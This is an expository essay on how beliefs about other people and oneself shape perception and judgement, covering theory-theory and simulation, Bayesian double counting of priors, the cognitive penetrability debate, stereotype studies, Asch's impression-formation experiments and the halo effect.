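# How theories of other people and of oneself distort perception and judgement

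## What is a theory of a person, and when does it distort?

A theory of a person is a set of beliefs, often unstated, about what someone is like and why they act as they do. People use these theories to explain what others have done and to predict what they will do next. Social psychologists study them under names such as person perception and implicit personality theory. Philosophers of mind have long disputed the related question of how people work out what goes on in another mind.

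Suppose a manager believes a colleague is careless, and he sends her a report a day late. She concludes that he forgot the deadline. A second manager, who has no opinion of him, might wonder whether he received the figures late. Both managers have the same evidence, but their conclusions differ because of what the first one already believed.

Carelessness, in this example, is a trait, or a lasting disposition to behave in a certain way. Theories of a person usually contain traits, but they can also contain goals, fears, habits and circumstances ("he is slow in spring because of the audit"). The mix depends on who the other person is. In the experiments in *The personality of familiar and significant people*, people relied less on traits, and more on the psychological states that link a situation to a response, as they came to know someone better, but only if that person was important to them.

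A schema is organised knowledge about a kind of thing, which lets a person fill in what they have not observed. The manager's schema of a careless employee may include unchecked figures and an untidy desk, though she has never seen this man's desk. A stereotype is a theory of a group applied to one of its members, as when she expects errors from him because he came from the sales department. In the leading models of impression formation, according to Ratner (2020) in *Social Cognition*, people first try to see a person as a member of a group. If the person does not fit, they look for a subgroup that fits better, and they treat the person as a unique individual only if that fails.

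The manager also has a theory of herself, or self-theory, which covers her traits, skills, motives and objectivity. If she thinks she judges staff fairly, she has less reason to check her view of this employee.

The idea that ordinary people hold something like a psychological theory owes a great deal to Fritz Heider. In 1944 he and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described it as a story about characters with intentions. In his 1958 book on interpersonal relations, he treated everyday explanation as a "naive psychology" that sorts the causes of an action into those in the person and those in the surroundings. In 1954 Jerome Bruner and Renato Tagiuri had reviewed the research on how people perceive personality, and Simply Psychology's *Implicit Personality Theory* credits their review with the phrase "naive, implicit personality theory".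 EBSCO's *Implicit personality theory* attributes the first use of the shorter term to Lee Cronbach in 1955. Both terms mean a person's beliefs about which traits go together. George Kelly, a clinical psychologist, went further that year and compared everyone to a scientist. He thought each person judges others on a private set of two-ended scales, which he called personal constructs (careful or careless, warm or cold), makes predictions from them, and revises them when the predictions fail. Two managers with different constructs would then differ in the questions they ask about the colleague as well as in their verdicts, and one might never have considered whether he was careful.

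### Theories, simulations and models of a particular person

Kelly's comparison with science suggests that people understand one another by applying general principles, a view philosophers call theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example: if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action. People can rely on this principle without being able to state it.

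Simulation theory is the main rival. Its defenders hold that people mostly do without a store of principles, because they can use their own minds as a model. To predict a chess opponent's move, a player imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what move she would make, and attributes that decision to the opponent. The encyclopedia uses a comparison from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in which an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave either by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model and watching it.

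The two views imply different kinds of mistakes, and Saxe (2005) bases an argument on this difference in *Against simulation*. In her example, an inner tube leaves a spiral waterslide a foot above the pool. Many people draw it following a curved path to the water, as though it kept some of the slide's curve, and almost nobody draws it bending the other way. People who instead slid a miniature tube down a scale model would also make mistakes, but their errors would scatter evenly around the true landing point. Errors that all fall on one side are therefore a sign of a wrong theory.

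Saxe then looks for one-sided errors in reasoning about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a young child and an adult sat before two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow beads. Someone moved a bead from the red-and-green dish into an opaque bag, under cover, and only the child knew that it was green. Asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red. That answer makes sense if four-year-olds follow a false rule, that a person who does not know something must be wrong about it. Children who were guessing would sometimes have said yellow, which none did, and children who assumed the adult knew what they knew would have said green.

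The other half of Saxe's evidence comes from adults. The best-known example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a learner what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an accomplice and received none. Of 40 participants, 26 went on to the strongest shock. Fourteen psychology students at Yale, given a full description of the set-up, had predicted that between 0 and 3 per cent would. Saxe attributes such surprises to an overly rosy theory of how people think and act.

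Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, dispute the inference. The students who made the predictions sat calmly with a description, and nobody in a laboratory coat was giving them orders. If they simulated a participant, they left out the pressure and therefore the pull towards obedience it produces. When everyone leaves out the same input, everyone's answer shifts in the same direction. This seems right, and it means that a one-sided error cannot by itself show that the students used a theory. But unless simulation theorists can say beforehand which of other people's biases an observer will leave out, they can make nearly any one-sided error fit their account. Short and Riggs also object to theory-theory on the ground that a rule can correctly describe an inference without having produced it.

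A study of married couples by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, which Saxe also cites, seems harder for simulation theory to explain. Each spouse rated their own responsibility for good and bad events in the marriage, then predicted the other's ratings. Spouses claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but they expected their partners to claim more of the good and less of the bad. They predicted a bias that their partners did not show. Short and Riggs argue that a mismatch of feeling can also explain overly cynical expectations, but a belief that "people flatter themselves" is the more obvious explanation.

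The characteristic error of simulation is egocentric. A person who uses her own mind as a model of someone else's must set aside whatever the other person doesn't share, and this takes effort, so some of it still affects her judgement. The usual example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. Even Saxe grants that simulation explains this well. If the manager in the example is late only when she has forgotten, she may conclude that her colleague forgot, without holding any general principle about late reports.

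A deeper difficulty is that people must know which of their own traits to set aside. Newen's *Understanding Others* (2015) describes a very thrifty person trying to predict whether somebody else will buy an ice cream. The other person wants one, has money and is near a café. The thrifty observer simulates the choice by imagining herself in the other's place, decides not to buy, and wrongly expects the other to decline as well. To avoid the error, she would have to know already that her thrift is peculiar to her, but she was supposed to learn from the simulation how the other person differs from her.

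Newen concludes that people rely mostly on stored models of particular persons and groups. Some are explicit, such as what one could tell a stranger about one's brother, and others are implicit and show only in how one deals with him. He thinks the older dispute conflated how people obtain information about someone in a given situation with how they store what they already know. Theory, simulation and direct perception can all contribute information to the same model.

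In a related proposal, *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) compares minds with faces and suggests that people locate each mind in a "Mind-space" whose dimensions are the ways in which minds vary. A later paper, *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, sets out what this implies about accuracy. Someone may have a poor map of this space, for instance because they misjudge which characteristics go together. They may also have a good map but put a particular person in the wrong place on it, combine the person's place badly with the facts of the situation, or not use the map at all. A poor map should lead someone to misjudge nearly everyone, whereas putting one person in the wrong place affects only judgements of that person. On this account, the manager could judge the rest of her department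 very well and still be wrong about one man for years.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most specialists now agree that both theorising and simulation matter, but the evidence does not yet settle how much each contributes. A theory of a person, in the broad sense defined above, is compatible with any of these accounts. It requires only that people's beliefs about someone, however stored, affect how they explain and predict that person's behaviour.

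### Perception, judgement and error

Perception is what someone sees or hears, and judgement is what they conclude from it. The manager perceives a misspelt name on page two and judges that the writer did not check his work. Psychologists disagree about whether beliefs alter perception itself, but they agree that beliefs direct attention and so affect what people perceive. Ratner describes work by White and Carlston on how this happens. Someone who assumes that Brian is honest first checks whether the assumption fits the present scene. If it does, she shifts most of her attention to people she knows less about, and fills in what she misses about Brian from her idea of an honest person. She keeps a little attention on him in case something does not fit, and if she catches a lie, she gives him her full attention again. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it means that she notices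 less about Brian than about the people she knows less well.

Errors in judgement differ in their pattern. Suppose that every report contains five mistakes, and the manager guesses the number before reading. Guesses of 3, 7, 4 and 6 are wrong each time, but they average five, so the error is random. Guesses of 7, 8, 7 and 6 average seven, and the surplus of two is bias: an error that keeps its direction. Statisticians combine the two in one formula:

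average squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the spread of the guesses around their own average. The first set scores 0 for bias plus 2.5 for variance, and the second scores 4 plus 0.5. Averaging more guesses shrinks random error towards zero but doesn't change the bias, so a committee of managers who share one theory of the colleague is little better than a single manager.

Perception or judgement is distorted when it departs from what the evidence and reasonable prior knowledge support. Distortion differs from error, because a person can reason well from good information and still be wrong about somebody, or can reach a true conclusion through reasoning that doesn't justify it.

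### Bayes' rule and the belief counted twice

It is tempting to say that a fair manager would forget what she knows of the colleague and look only at the report. The theory of probability gives no support to this. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the colleague is careless, divided by its probability if he is careful. Suppose the manager's past dealings with him justify odds of 4 to 1 that he is careless, a probability of 80 per cent, and that careless people hand in 40 per cent of their reports late and careful people 20 per cent. A late report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so her odds should double to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. Another manager, whose experience justified odds of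 1 to 4, should move to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. The two managers still disagree after seeing the same report, but neither has distorted anything. Sound reasoning can also lead to mistakes about individuals. If the first manager rightly holds odds of 4 to 1 that each of a group of colleagues is careless, one in five of them will be careful, and she will be wrong about those colleagues.

The rule determines how to revise the starting odds, but it takes those odds as given. If they came from office gossip or from a stereotype with no basis in fact, the error will carry over into the revised odds even if the arithmetic is correct.

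A different fault can appear even when the starting odds are sound. Imagine that the colleague now sends five reports which are exactly as likely from a careful person as from a careless one. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The manager should begin at 4 to 1 and end at 4 to 1, however many of them she reads. But suppose that, because she believes him careless, every report strikes her as 1.5 times likelier to come from a careless person. Her odds then go from 4 to 6, to 9, to 13.5, to 20.25, and after the fifth report to about 30 to 1:

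4 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 30.4

Her confidence has risen from 80 to 97 per cent on no evidence. She correctly counted her prior belief in the starting odds, but then wrongly counted it again in each likelihood ratio.

The slip is easy to make because it resembles a reasonable inference. When the manager finds an ambiguous mistake, one that careful and careless people make equally often, she may reasonably think that a careless person probably made it, because she already put the chance that he is careless at 80 per cent. She goes wrong if she then counts the mistake as further evidence of his carelessness and raises the 80 per cent.

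Double counting also hides evidence against the manager's theory. A report that is 1.5 times likelier from a careful person should lower her odds from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. With the same tilt in her reading, the two factors cancel and the report looks neutral. Years of mildly good work could therefore leave her odds unchanged. If a second manager started at 1 to 4, with an equal tilt in the colleague's favour, the five neutral reports would take him to about 1 to 30. The two managers' odds would differ by a factor of 16 before they read the reports and by a factor of more than 900 afterwards.

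The tilt of 1.5 is an invented figure. The calculation gives the same result whether the manager fails to notice the careful passages or notices everything and weighs it badly. A colleague who read the five reports without knowing who wrote them could supply likelihood ratios unaffected by the manager's belief, and would put each at 1.

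## Does a belief about someone change what is seen, or only what is concluded?

The manager arrives at the same odds whether she overlooks the careful passages in her colleague's report or reads them and gives them too little weight, but the remedies differ. If she read them, she can go back over her reasoning. If her belief kept her from seeing them, she has no judgement of them to reconsider, so only rereading the report or having someone else read it will help.

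### One film, two colleges

In November 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the field with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later went off with a broken leg. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and each college's newspaper blamed the other side. A week after the game, Hastorf and Cantril surveyed psychology students at both colleges for *They Saw a Game* (1954). At Princeton 93 per cent called the game "rough and dirty", against 42 per cent at Dartmouth. Among Princeton students, 86 per cent thought Dartmouth had started the rough play, while 53 per cent of Dartmouth students thought both teams had.

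These answers could reflect gossip, since many of the students had not been at the match. Hastorf and Cantril therefore showed the same film to a smaller group at each college and asked the viewers to mark every infraction as they saw it. The averages were:

| Viewers | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

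The two groups agreed about Princeton's conduct, so Princeton's viewers were either stricter specifically about Dartmouth or saw more of what Dartmouth did. They also rated about two of Dartmouth's infractions "flagrant" for each one they rated "mild", whereas Dartmouth students rated about equal numbers "flagrant" and "mild".

Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe, because each viewer experienced only those events that meant something to him. They describe a Dartmouth alumnus who watched Princeton's copy of the film, could not find the infractions he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the missing part.

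The counts don't show whether the students saw different things or judged the same things differently, because a viewer has to notice a contact and then decide that it broke the rules. Suppose the film shows 20 doubtful contacts by Dartmouth players. A viewer who notices 14 and judges 70 per cent of them illegal will mark 9.8 infractions, the Princeton average. A viewer who notices the same 14 but judges 31 per cent illegal will mark about 4.3, the Dartmouth average. But a viewer who notices only six and judges 70 per cent illegal will mark 4.2, nearly the same. A loyal student might also recognise an infraction but leave it off the form. The alumnus seems not to have noticed the infractions, but his is only one case.

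Hastorf and Cantril also had no neutral viewers to compare with the partisans, and the Princeton students saw the film about a month after the Dartmouth students, so they had more time to absorb their college's version of events. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, point out that the study is widely cited as evidence of unwitting distortion, though it linked partisanship to viewers' judgements of who was at fault. The study is good evidence that loyalty affects reports of an event, as it also affects partisans' judgements of whether the news is biased. It does not show whether the difference arose in what the students saw, remembered, concluded or chose to report.

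### What would count as a change in seeing

Philosophers and psychologists call perception cognitively penetrable if beliefs, desires or other thoughts can alter visual processing itself. The opposing view is that vision is modular, so it works largely on the light reaching the eyes and has no access to most of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the usual argument for modularity. Two identical grey patches on different backgrounds can look like different shades, even to someone who has just measured them.

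By 2016 the evidence seemed to show that thought affects sight. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects. Some reported that people see hills as steeper when they wear a heavy backpack, or see desirable objects as closer. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of the papers gave compelling evidence that thought changes what people see.

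Their argument depends on separating a change in visual processing from a change in the input to vision. If a person closes her eyes because she wants darkness, her desire changes what she sees, but nobody would conclude that desires affect visual processing itself. They treat eye movements and many shifts of attention in the same way. If Dartmouth students spent the film watching Princeton's players, loyalty changed what reached the students' eyes but not how their vision worked.

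### The dispute over the lightness of faces

Most of the reported effects are too small for anyone to notice. A hundred-dollar bill, for example, doesn't look noticeably closer than a one-dollar bill. The exception comes from Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji, who in 2006 made composite photographs of a Black face and a White face and matched them for mean luminance, the average intensity of light coming from the image. The Black face still looks darker to most people. When participants adjusted a grey patch, or a copy of a face, until its shade seemed to match the face they were judging, they also set it darker for the Black face.

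Levin and Banaji attributed the difference in apparent lightness to knowledge about race. But photographs of Black and White faces differ in many details of shading, any of which could affect how light a face looks. So they also tested line drawings filled with a uniform grey, and found a much smaller effect. In another test, people judged racially ambiguous faces lighter when they were labelled "White" than when they were labelled "Black". Bitter (2014), in *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?*, reports that supporters of penetrability regard the labelled faces as especially strong evidence, but he criticises that reading.

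Firestone and Scholl (2014), in *Can you experience ‘top-down’ effects on perception?*, blurred the photographs until most people could no longer make out anyone's race, while keeping the average luminance equal. If knowledge of race caused the illusion, the blurring should have removed it. They asked 100 people online which image was lighter (or darker), and hid the question among others about size, blur and attractiveness. Afterwards 83 per cent said the two faces looked the same race. Firestone and Scholl then excluded everyone who saw a difference in race, suspected the purpose or failed an attention check. Of the 65 who remained, 72 per cent still judged the blurred Black face darker or the blurred White face lighter, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In an exact repeat, 65 per cent of 63 people did the same.

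Some of these people might have noticed a racial difference but been too unsure to report it. A further experiment therefore asked 500 new participants to choose a race for each blurred face from four options. Of the 223 who chose the same race for both faces and passed the other checks, 61 per cent showed the effect. When the experiment was repeated, the figure was 66 per cent of 186. On this account, the likely cause is shading. The Black face has a darker jaw and lighter patches on the cheekbones and brow, as though under stronger light, and the White face has darker eyes.

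Lewis Baker and Levin replied in 2016 that these measures of perceived race were not sensitive enough. They found that people could detect the race of the blurred faces when given a forced choice, and that their judgements of lightness often agreed with the race they assigned. Firestone and Scholl's own figures are consistent with this objection, since at least some viewers could evidently still get some information about race from the blurred faces. When participants had to pick a race, 29 per cent called the blurred Black face African-American, while only 8 per cent said so of the blurred White face.

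But agreement between judgements of race and lightness doesn't show which produced the other. If one face looks darker because of its shading, a viewer forced to guess will be more likely to call it Black. Firestone and Scholl had already raised this possibility. They also granted that their result could not rule out an effect of race in the clear photographs, or unconscious recognition of race in the blurred ones. *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent* (2018) adds that blurring may preserve broad differences in contrast caused by the shapes of the faces, and that these could affect perceived lightness by themselves.

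Later work has confirmed that the illusion is common and added clues about its cause. *Hearing in color*, by Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues, extended the finding to a sample in Natal, Brazil. *Face Lightness Distortion Effect*, a conference poster by Nichiporuk, Knoblauch and colleagues (2017) that was not peer reviewed, found that race influenced the perceived lightness of upright faces more than that of inverted ones. Inverting a picture leaves the brightness of every pixel unchanged but makes the face harder to recognise as one, so this result favours Levin and Banaji. It isn't decisive, because an inverted face also appears to be lit from below.

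Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues (2018), in *The "face race lightness illusion"*, tracked people's eyes and found that they looked longer at the bright parts of the African face than one would expect from their gaze on the European one. Their pupils were also smaller, which lets in less light. Pupil size was unrelated to scores on a test of implicit racial attitudes, and Levin and Banaji had likewise found no correlation between racial attitudes and the distortion. If race affects perceived lightness here, the cause is more likely to be the racial category than dislike of the people in it.

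Philosophers still debate the question, and Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*, sides with Levin and Banaji. The photographs now look like weak evidence that beliefs change vision, since a difference in shading is enough to produce much of the illusion. The ambiguous faces are better evidence, because the same picture appears under both labels. But Levin and Banaji had told participants that the research was about "how people perceive the shading of faces of different races", so participants could have guessed what answer the experimenters expected.

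### From seeing to saying

Firestone and Scholl's critique lists six pitfalls, one of which is that participants may guess what an experiment is testing. Frank Durgin and colleagues found that people who put on a heavy backpack before estimating a slope could work out the hypothesis, and that giving them a false explanation for the backpack removed its effect on their estimates. Someone told that a stranger has a criminal record and then asked to rate how threatening his face looks can guess the hypothesis at least as easily.

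Another pitfall is to look only for results that would confirm the theory. Firestone and Scholl illustrate this with El Greco, whose painted figures are oddly long. Some people once supposed that an eye defect made the world look stretched to him. But his canvas would have looked stretched too, so the distortions would have cancelled and his figures would have had normal proportions. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to an experiment in which people who had thought about an unethical act rated a room as darker on a numerical scale. They replaced the numbers with grey patches. If the world had looked darker, the patches would have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished. The effect remained, so it can't have come from how the room looked. They raise a similar objection to Levin and Banaji's experiments in which people adjusted one copy of a face to match another.

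The remaining pitfalls are low-level differences between pictures, as in the blurred faces, and confusing seeing with judging, with attending, or with remembering or recognising. All of these matter when we study how people perceive each other. Someone who says "He looked hostile" may be describing a visual experience or a conclusion drawn from his folded arms, and a rating scale can't separate the two. A witness who recognises a familiar face faster than another witness may have the same visual experience and only find the name sooner.

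Critics object that Firestone and Scholl define perception too narrowly. Their examples are colours, shapes and sizes, but what people most want to know about each other is whether a smile is mocking or a shove is deliberate. A belief that changes those impressions matters a great deal even if it doesn't change how light the face looks. Their treatment of attention is also disputed. Closing one's eyes changes the input, but attending to one part of a scene also changes activity within the visual system. Raftopoulos argues in *Studies on cognitively driven attention suggest that late vision is cognitively penetrated* (2016) that thought affects late vision, mainly through attention to places and objects, but does not affect early vision. The dispute is partly about what counts as perception, since both sides can agree that a suspicious person looks at different things and still disagree about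 whether that is a change in perception.

### Evidence from hand movements and brain scans

Jonathan Freeman and his colleagues have tried to measure how stereotypes influence people before they give an answer. In their mouse-tracking task, a participant clicks a button at the bottom of the screen, sees a face, and moves the cursor to one of two labels in the top corners, such as "Male" and "Female". If the path bends towards the label the participant doesn't choose, the researchers infer that this category was also briefly active. The cursor might first drift towards "Male" when a participant correctly classes a Black woman as female, because common stereotypes of Black people overlap with those of men.

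Stolier and Freeman (2016), in *Neural pattern similarity reveals the inherent intersection of social categories*, combined this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They treated two categories as similar in the brain if faces from both produced similar patterns of activity. Their first study, with 17 participants, covered seven categories of race, sex and emotion. The more similar the stereotypes of two categories were, the more participants' hands tended to veer toward one while choosing the other, with a correlation of 0.47. In the second study, with 26 participants, each person's own stereotypes predicted their hand movements even after the researchers controlled for the group's average stereotypes and for three measures of how alike the photographs were. Similarities between categories in the hand movements matched similarities in activity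 patterns in the fusiform gyrus, a region important for recognising faces, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

A match of this kind doesn't show where the stereotype enters. Feedback might carry it to the fusiform gyrus while a person looks at a face, or years of learning might have built it into that region. Barnett, Brooks and Freeman (2020), in *Stereotypes bias face perception via orbitofrontal–fusiform cortical interaction*, tried to separate these possibilities. They recruited 40 people and analysed scans from 34, who viewed photographs of angry and happy men and women. In some runs, each face appeared for 33 milliseconds before a patch of visual noise replaced it. The noise keeps people from consciously seeing the face and reduces feedback from the front of the brain. In other runs, the face stayed on for 167 milliseconds and was easy to see.

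Outside the scanner, people's hand movements bent further towards the wrong label for angry women than for angry men (0.50 versus 0.41 on the researchers' measure), and further for happy men than for happy women (0.43 versus 0.38). People who more strongly stereotyped men as angry and women as happy showed this pattern more strongly. That link was not statistically significant in the original sample but was significant in an online replication with 142 people.

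Such results are hard to interpret because angry faces and male faces share some features, such as a heavier-looking brow. In the wider region around the fusiform gyrus, brain patterns for angry and male faces were about equally similar whether or not people consciously saw the faces, so shared features may explain the similarity. Barnett and colleagues therefore tested whether each person's brain patterns matched that person's own biases, beyond the group's average. They did when the faces were visible but not when the noise hid them. People whose orbitofrontal and fusiform activity became less closely linked under masking also tended to lose more of the bias. This last result is weak, with a correlation of 0.33 that reaches the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers tested for one direction.

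Stereotypes therefore seem to affect how people process a face within the first second or two, while they are still choosing an answer. This doesn't prove that stereotypes make an angry man's face look angrier. The hand's path can bend because two responses are competing to control it. Masking removes awareness as well as feedback, so the loss of either could explain the change. Firestone and Scholl point out that visual areas also take part in imagery and recall, so activity there doesn't have to come from seeing. Barnett and colleagues measured stereotypes by asking what a typical American would think, so their results concern associations that people have learned, which may not be part of any theory they would endorse.

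### Expectations as part of perceiving

The light reaching the eye is compatible with many different scenes, so the visual system needs assumptions to settle on one. According to the predictive-processing account, the brain continually predicts what its senses are about to receive and compares the prediction with what arrives. When they agree well enough, the prediction helps fill in missing detail. A mismatch, called a prediction error, leads the brain to revise the assumption behind the prediction.

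Bach and Schenke (2017) propose in *Predictive social perception* that people constantly use their theories of someone to predict what that person will do next. Such a theory may concern anything from the goal of a single reach to a lasting trait. If an observer thinks a friend is on a diet, she expects his hand to pass over the cake. If he takes a slice, she may conclude that he has given up the diet.

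The effect on perception is easiest to express as a weighted average:

perceived position = w × predicted position + (1 − w) × sensed position

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the view is poor. Suppose a hand disappears from view 50 millimetres from a glass and w is 0.2. An observer who thinks the hand is reaching for the glass might predict a distance of 40 millimetres and perceive 48, while one who thinks it is pulling away might predict 60 and perceive 52. These figures are invented, but Bach, with Matthew Hudson and others, found a shift of this kind when participants watched hands reach towards or withdraw from objects and judged where each hand vanished. For identical movements, participants placed that point closer to the object when they thought the person meant to pick it up.

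This is more direct evidence than a rating of hostility, since the judged position can be checked against the hand's actual position on the screen. But participants gave their judgement after the hand had gone, so memory may have contributed to the shift. The general theory of predictive processing doesn't settle the argument about penetrability either. Firestone and Scholl accept that vision makes inferences, such as allowing for shadow when estimating the shade of a surface. They think these assumptions belong to the visual system and are unaffected by what the person believes. Predictive processing needs the further claim that beliefs about a particular person's goals or character influence visual processing enough to change the percept, which remains in dispute.

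If a belief about someone can change what is seen, double counting is harder to avoid. Suppose the manager expects her colleague to be annoyed, and his expression is one that calm and annoyed people wear equally often. If her expectation affects what she sees, his face may look rather annoyed to her, and she may treat that as new evidence. She would then be counting her expectation twice, though no step in her reasoning would feel like a mistake.

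Some differences in how people see others can be explained without a belief. Most people find faces of their own race easier to tell apart. In 2025 Moaz Shoura, Dirk Walther and Adrian Nestor used image-generating software to reconstruct how faces of another race appear to viewers, and the reconstructions looked younger than they should have. The Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information*, which describes the work, attributes the difficulty of telling other-race faces apart to the information people take from faces and their experience with them. Someone may therefore confuse two colleagues of another race without holding any relevant belief about either.

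### Attention, interpretation and memory

Even if Firestone and Scholl are entirely right about vision, a theory of a person can still change what someone learns from watching that person, because it can direct attention. In White and Carlston's work, observers looked away from people whose character they thought they knew. Similarly, a football supporter who follows one team's players will miss much of what the other team does, but still feel he watched the game because he doesn't notice what he missed.

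Two people can look at the same thing and interpret it differently. Their interpretations depend partly on the categories they have in mind, which even the wording of a question can influence. Tskhay and Rule (2015) studied how people classify racially ambiguous faces when the available answers change. They built on earlier evidence that North Americans treat White as the default race and classify an ambiguous face as Black more readily when choosing between White and Black than when given some other sets of labels. Behaviour is open to an even wider range of interpretations. A player's late tackle, for example, can be interpreted as malice, clumsiness or a fair attempt at the ball.

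Beliefs can also affect judgement through memory. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. The finding started a movement, the New Look, which held that needs and values shape perception. As Firestone and Scholl recount, follow-up work by Launor Carter and Kermit Schooler in 1949 found the distortion only when children judged the coins from memory, not while looking at them. Most judgements of other people are also made from memory. The manager has her colleague's report in front of her for an hour, but when she writes his appraisal in the spring, she will rely largely on what she remembers of it.

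## What do people assume about other people's character?

A manager filling in an appraisal form has to rate her colleague's initiative, honesty and manner with clients as well as his accuracy. She has hardly ever seen him with a client, but she probably won't leave that line blank. She can fill it in by assuming that certain traits go together, for example that careless people are also brusque. Even when she has seen him at work, she has to assume that behaviour reveals character. Without that assumption, she could conclude from a late report only that he was late that week.

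### Which traits seem to go together

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of traits to students and asked them to describe a person with those traits. One group of 90 heard that someone was intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. A second group of 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Each student wrote a short sketch, then went through pairs of opposites and picked the word that suited the person better. In the "warm" group 91 per cent chose "generous" over "ungenerous", while most of the "cold" group chose "ungenerous". The "warm" group also tended to judge the person happier, funnier and more popular.

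Nobody had told the students whether the person was generous, so they inferred it from an implicit personality theory. The theory was fairly specific. The two groups gave much the same answers about whether he was honest, reliable, serious or strong. If "warm" had simply made everything about him look better, those answers should have differed too.

Asch then left out both "warm" and "cold". Of the 56 students who heard only the other six traits, 23 picked "warm" when the checklist offered a choice between the two. Their remaining choices were almost identical to those of students who had heard "warm" in the list. People evidently assume a trait this basic when they aren't told it.

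Asch wanted to know how people combine traits into one impression. The simplest possibility is that they add them up:

impression = a + b + c + d + e

Asch thought that the traits in a list change one another's meaning, rather than each adding a fixed amount to the overall impression. When he put "warm" in a list with obedient, weak, shallow, unambitious and vain, one student took it to mean "a dog-like affection". In a list with shrewd and unscrupulous, most students thought the warmth was insincere. Students who looked for synonyms of "calm" found gentler ones for a kind, wise and honest person than for a cruel, shrewd and unscrupulous one. A fixed sum is clearly too simple, but the synonyms may have a more ordinary explanation than Asch's, which is that "calm" has several senses in English and a listener has to choose the most likely one.

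The order of the words also made a difference. When Asch described a person as intelligent and industrious first, and as stubborn and envious later, most students thought the person able but flawed. When Asch read the same six words in reverse order, most thought the person's problems got in the way of his abilities. Asch suggested that the first words set a direction and that listeners fit the later ones to it. If so, they risk double counting, since they may take "critical" as further proof of cleverness in a man they already think clever. But when 24 students heard both orders, 10 said their impression stayed the same. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found only a small effect of order.

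Many textbooks describe only Asch's "warm" and "cold" experiment, and present it as evidence that warmth matters more than competence. Nauts, Langer and colleagues (2014), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, tested that claim by repeating three of Asch's experiments online with 1,023 people. Among those who saw the "warm" list, 55 per cent ranked "intelligent" as the trait most important to their impression. Only 20 per cent ranked "warm" first, and overall it ranked no higher than would be expected by chance. Rankings of "cold" were split, with 30 per cent putting it first and 29 per cent putting it last.

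Replacing "warm" with "cold" still had a clear effect on what people wrote. Descriptions of the warm person contained on average 3.2 more positive than negative words, compared with 1.8 for the cold person. Replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no such difference. FORRT lists the replication as a failure, but it failed only to support the claim that warmth comes first. Asch never made that claim, and said his list contained other central traits.

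The rankings also depend on people knowing what influenced them. Nauts and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know this, and good evidence supports this doubt.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term after studying how army officers rated their men. For three of the raters, Thorndike (1920) found that ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between two ratings, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) He thought such figures "too high and too even". *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.51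 with physique and 0.64 with character.

A correlation between judgements of people's ability and fitness can't prove that one judgement influenced the other, because able people may really be fitter on average. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, note that a rater's tastes can also produce a correlation. A football player may like hearty men and find brawn handsome, while a drama student likes wit and finds lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate, even if neither student lets one judgement affect the other.

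To rule this out, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one he said he enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. In the other he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. At the University of Michigan, 118 students each watched one version and rated how much they would like him on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the friendly version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the friendly version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group but irritated the great majority of the second.

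The lecturer might have smiled more in the friendly interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two. This is a good check on his looks, but it doesn't rule out that he spoke more harshly in the cold interview, so the result for his accent is less secure.

The ratings themselves may also not have been mistaken. The students were predicting how appealing or irritating they would find each feature if they took his course, and a student who expects to dislike a teacher may be right that his accent will soon annoy her.

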